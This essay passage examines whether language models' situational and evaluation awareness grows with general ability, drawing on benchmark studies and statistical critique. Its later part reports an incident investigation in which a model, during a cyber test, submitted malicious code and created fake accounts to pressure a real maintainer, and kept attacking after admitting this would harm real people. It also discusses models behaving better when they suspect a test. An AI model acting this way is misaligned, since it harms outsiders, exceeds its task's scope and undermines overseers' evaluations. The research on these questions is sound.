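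## Whether situational awareness rises with general ability

The fourth premise also covers situational awareness, a model's ability to understand its own situation and act accordingly. A system with lasting aims of its own would need some, because it couldn't plan far ahead without knowing what it can affect. Situational awareness could also make evidence about conduct less reliable, because a model with good evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from real use, might behave better in tests than elsewhere.

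### Knowing without wanting

A model with broad knowledge could know a great deal about itself without having any goal. Training text contains thousands of articles about language models, and developers then train each model to state its name and who made it. A model can learn facts about itself, such as that it doesn't eat, in the same way it learns that whales aren't fish.

A model can also learn to recognise tests from the wide range of text it was trained on. Benchmark questions often have lettered options, tidy wording and exactly one right answer, and real users seldom write like that. A model trained on many exam papers can pick up on these features without having any goal concerning the test result.

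A model that acts on knowledge of its own situation may still be pursuing a goal the user supplied, even though acting on that knowledge sounds more like agency than only having it. For example, a model that warns that it can't look up today's news is using this knowledge to answer the user's question.

Situational awareness should therefore rise with general ability whether or not models have aims of their own. A model without it would be a poor candidate for a unified agent, but a model may have it simply because it knows a lot.

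### From the Situational Awareness Dataset to AwarenessBench

The first large test was the Situational Awareness Dataset, which Rudolf Laine and co-workers published in 2024. It has more than 13,000 questions in seven categories. Among other things, models had to recognise their own writing, predict their own behaviour, tell tests from real use, and follow instructions that depend on knowing what they are. The 16 models' scores on general knowledge tests such as MMLU only partly predicted their results. Training pretrained models as assistants raised their scores on the dataset but not on general knowledge tests.

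*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reused some of these questions in a wider test of 18 models, the newest from August 2025, with 14,381 samples. The test covers 15 functions in four groups: metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), self-awareness, social awareness and situational awareness. It defines situational awareness unusually broadly, including ordinary reasoning tasks such as working out causes and planning how to stack blocks. Knowing that one is a language model counts as self-awareness instead.

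More advanced models generally did better. Overall scores ranged from 45.8 to 66.1, with Gemini 2.5 Pro at the top. The median model beat all three human groups on only one function, judging whether a text came from a model's training, testing or real use. People have little experience of that task, so the result is less impressive than it sounds.

Li and colleagues nevertheless call awareness a distinct capability, because models with similar general ability can have very different awareness scores. Their main example is DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, which had almost the same rating on a public leaderboard. They report that the two models differed by 24.2 points in awareness, which can't be right because the whole range of scores is only 20.3 points. An appendix gives the gap as 17.0 points, apparently for the 11 functions on which people could also be tested.

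Even a gap of 17 points is compatible with a fairly strong correlation. Suppose awareness correlated at 0.7 with general ability. The overall scores have a standard deviation of 6.5, so the part unrelated to general ability would have a standard deviation of

√(1 − 0.7²) × 6.5 = 4.6 points.

Among 18 models, the highest and lowest of these remainders would typically be about 17 points apart. Li and colleagues highlighted the largest difference they found, so it was likely to be striking. A correlation across all 18 models would be much better evidence for their claim than a difference between two of them.

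In the appendix, scores for the four groups are also positively correlated with each other. The six correlations range from 0.15 to 0.74 and average 0.42. The first principal component accounts for about 59% of the variance, well below the share in most collections of ordinary benchmarks. Awareness in this broad sense therefore has a moderate general factor. However, the self-awareness score seems to measure only how well a model judges whether it can answer a question, and to leave out the questions about being a language model.

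The 15 separate functions are much less uniform, with correlations between −0.70 and 0.91. Scores on two functions tended to fall as overall awareness rose, but both are scored in unusual ways. In the first, a model solves a problem and then lists the conditions it used. Li and colleagues counted only the problems each model had solved, so they judged more capable models on a harder set. The second measures whether a model gives the same answer when asked ten times about, for example, its favourite ice cream. Answering vanilla eight times and chocolate twice would score 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A model that recognised it can't taste anything would have no reason to keep choosing the same flavour, so its awareness could lower its score.

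### Recognising a test

Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, studied one part of situational awareness by having 37 publicly downloadable models judge whether each of 500 conversations came from a test or from real use. They scored the judgements by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen test a higher rating than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

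For example, suppose a model rates three tests 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two real conversations 0.6 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a test with a real conversation. The test has the higher rating in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A model that called everything a test with equal confidence would score 0.5.

Of the 37 models, 24 did better than chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.714. In an earlier study of the same kind of conversations, people scored 0.819 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, scored 0.789.

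AUROC rose by about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in model size. Instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, raised AUROC by 0.05 to 0.17 in models of the same size and family. At the rate above, a model would have to be about 5 to 270 times larger to get the same improvement from size alone. Letting models reason before answering made no reliable difference.

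Instruction tuning may have taught models to report what they already represented. Nayan and colleagues also used probes of the models' internal activity to distinguish tests from real use, on a different set of questions. The tuned model had the stronger signal in only four of their 11 pairs of tuned and untuned models. These figures are for the best layer of each network, which makes noisy results look better, but they give little sign that tuning generally improved the internal distinction.

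Studies disagree about whether the internal signal of evaluation awareness grows with model size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reported that it grows along a smooth curve in four model families. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) reported that probe scores fell from 0.756 in the smallest Gemma 2 model to 0.586 in the largest, and went up and down with size in the Qwen 2.5 family. Yet the tuned version of that largest Gemma 2 model was among the best at recognising tests when Nayan and colleagues asked it directly. A model's answers and its internal activity can evidently suggest opposite effects of size.

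Models sometimes appear to recognize tests when they are only recognizing the format. To separate the two, Nayan and colleagues used a set of 5,733 prompts that included real requests written like benchmark questions and test questions written casually. Gemma 2 9B, which had scored 0.676 on the conversations, scored 0.508 on this set. The best score was 0.622, from a model with only one billion parameters. Training on a wide range of text may teach a model what benchmarks look like without helping it identify a prompt's purpose.

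### What small samples can hide

Nayan and colleagues compared six measures of evaluation awareness and found a significant correlation in only one of the 15 pairs. Models that were better at recognising tests were less affected by changes in the wording around harmful requests. The correlation was strong (−0.79) and remained after the researchers controlled for model size. They conclude that evaluation awareness is not a single trait.

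The other 14 results are weaker evidence than they appear, because each correlation used only 32 to 36 models. Recognition of tests in conversations correlated at −0.18 with recognition in the prompts that separate format from purpose, but the true value could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.2. The models are also not all independent, since at least five of the Qwen3 models appear twice, once with reasoning on and once with it off.

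Noise weakens correlations further. If two measures truly correlate at 0.5 and each has a reliability of 0.5, the expected correlation between the scores is

0.5 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.25.

With 34 models, a correlation of that size would be statistically significant only about 30% of the time. Noise is a particular problem among the 13 models that didn't clearly beat chance, where most of the differences may be luck.

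But noise probably doesn't explain everything. With 500 conversations, the margin of error on a model's AUROC is roughly 0.05, while the models' scores ranged from about 0.5 to 0.71, so the conversation-based measure is precise enough to separate good models from bad ones. The drop in Gemma 2 9B's score also has a more specific explanation, because the model usually classified real requests as tests when they looked like benchmark questions. The evidence against one strong common trait is reasonable for these models, though some of the measures could still be moderately correlated.

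This evidence is much less informative about frontier models. The largest models had 32 billion parameters, and Nayan and colleagues tested only some models above 14 billion. Even Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than all of them. If recognising a test properly requires an ability that small models lack, their scores would mostly reflect shallow cues, and the measures might agree better among more capable models. Size is also only a rough measure of general ability, since a recent small model can outperform an older large one. To answer the question directly, researchers would need to compare models' situational awareness with the general factor in the same models' benchmark scores.

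### Newer models under test

More recent evidence comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a cybersecurity test in July 2026. The model submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, whom it had described as a "persona" belonging to the exercise.

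The technical report, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, includes a larger test in which eight models attempted 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. The researchers recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. They also read the models' reasoning for statements that the results of their actions were fake, which in these simulations was true:

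| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that results were fake |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |

Awareness of the simulation rose sharply over three successive OpenAI models, as would be expected if more capable models notice more flaws in a simulated internet. But *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) reports that the model often described the same targets as real at one point in a run and as simulated at another.

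Suspecting a fake environment is different from suspecting a test of one's behavior. Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned a possible test of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked it about the purpose afterwards, it identified such a test 45% of the time. Newer Claude models raised the possibility much more often, both unprompted and when asked.

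The newer Claude models also attacked far less, which could be due to better alignment, greater awareness of being tested, or both. Suppose a model attacks in 60% of runs when it suspects nothing and never when it suspects a test of its conduct. If it suspects a test in 2% of runs, it will attack in 59% of all runs. If a later version suspects one in 98% of runs, the rate will fall to 1%, even though that version is just as likely to attack when it suspects nothing. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much each cause contributed to the real improvement. The same doubt applies to any comparison of conduct between older and newer models, including the cheating rates described earlier.

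These rates don't show how well models tell tests from real use, because every run was a test. A model that always suspected a test would be right every time here, even though it would always be wrong in real use. Mythos 5 mistook real use for a test in the original incident. When the researchers later asked it whether the maintainer was real, it often argued that the project must be staged because it contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. In 12% of its answers, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign of a fake environment, although Anthropic had released the model in June 2026.

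Mythos 5 also failed to act on what it could work out. In simulated repeats of the incident, the researchers added to the model's notes up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With about four of them, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16. Five other models also frequently carried out attacks that they said, when asked, would harm real people. A model can therefore score well on questions about its situation without using the answers when it acts.

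Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", because all of the clearly invalid arguments they found supported the conclusion that let it continue its task. A simpler possibility is that the model had learned to expect simulated targets in cybersecurity exercises, which would also make its mistakes one-sided. But this doesn't explain as well why the model answered correctly when asked and then attacked anyway. If the researchers are right, pursuing a goal distorted the model's view of its situation, but that goal came from its instructions.

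A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test could be hiding an aim of its own, or it could have learned good conduct mainly from examples that resembled tests, so that noticing a test triggers that conduct. Greater awareness alone doesn't show which explanation is right. Evidence for a hidden aim would have to come from what the model does when it believes nobody is testing it, and the same aim would have to explain its behaviour across many different tasks.
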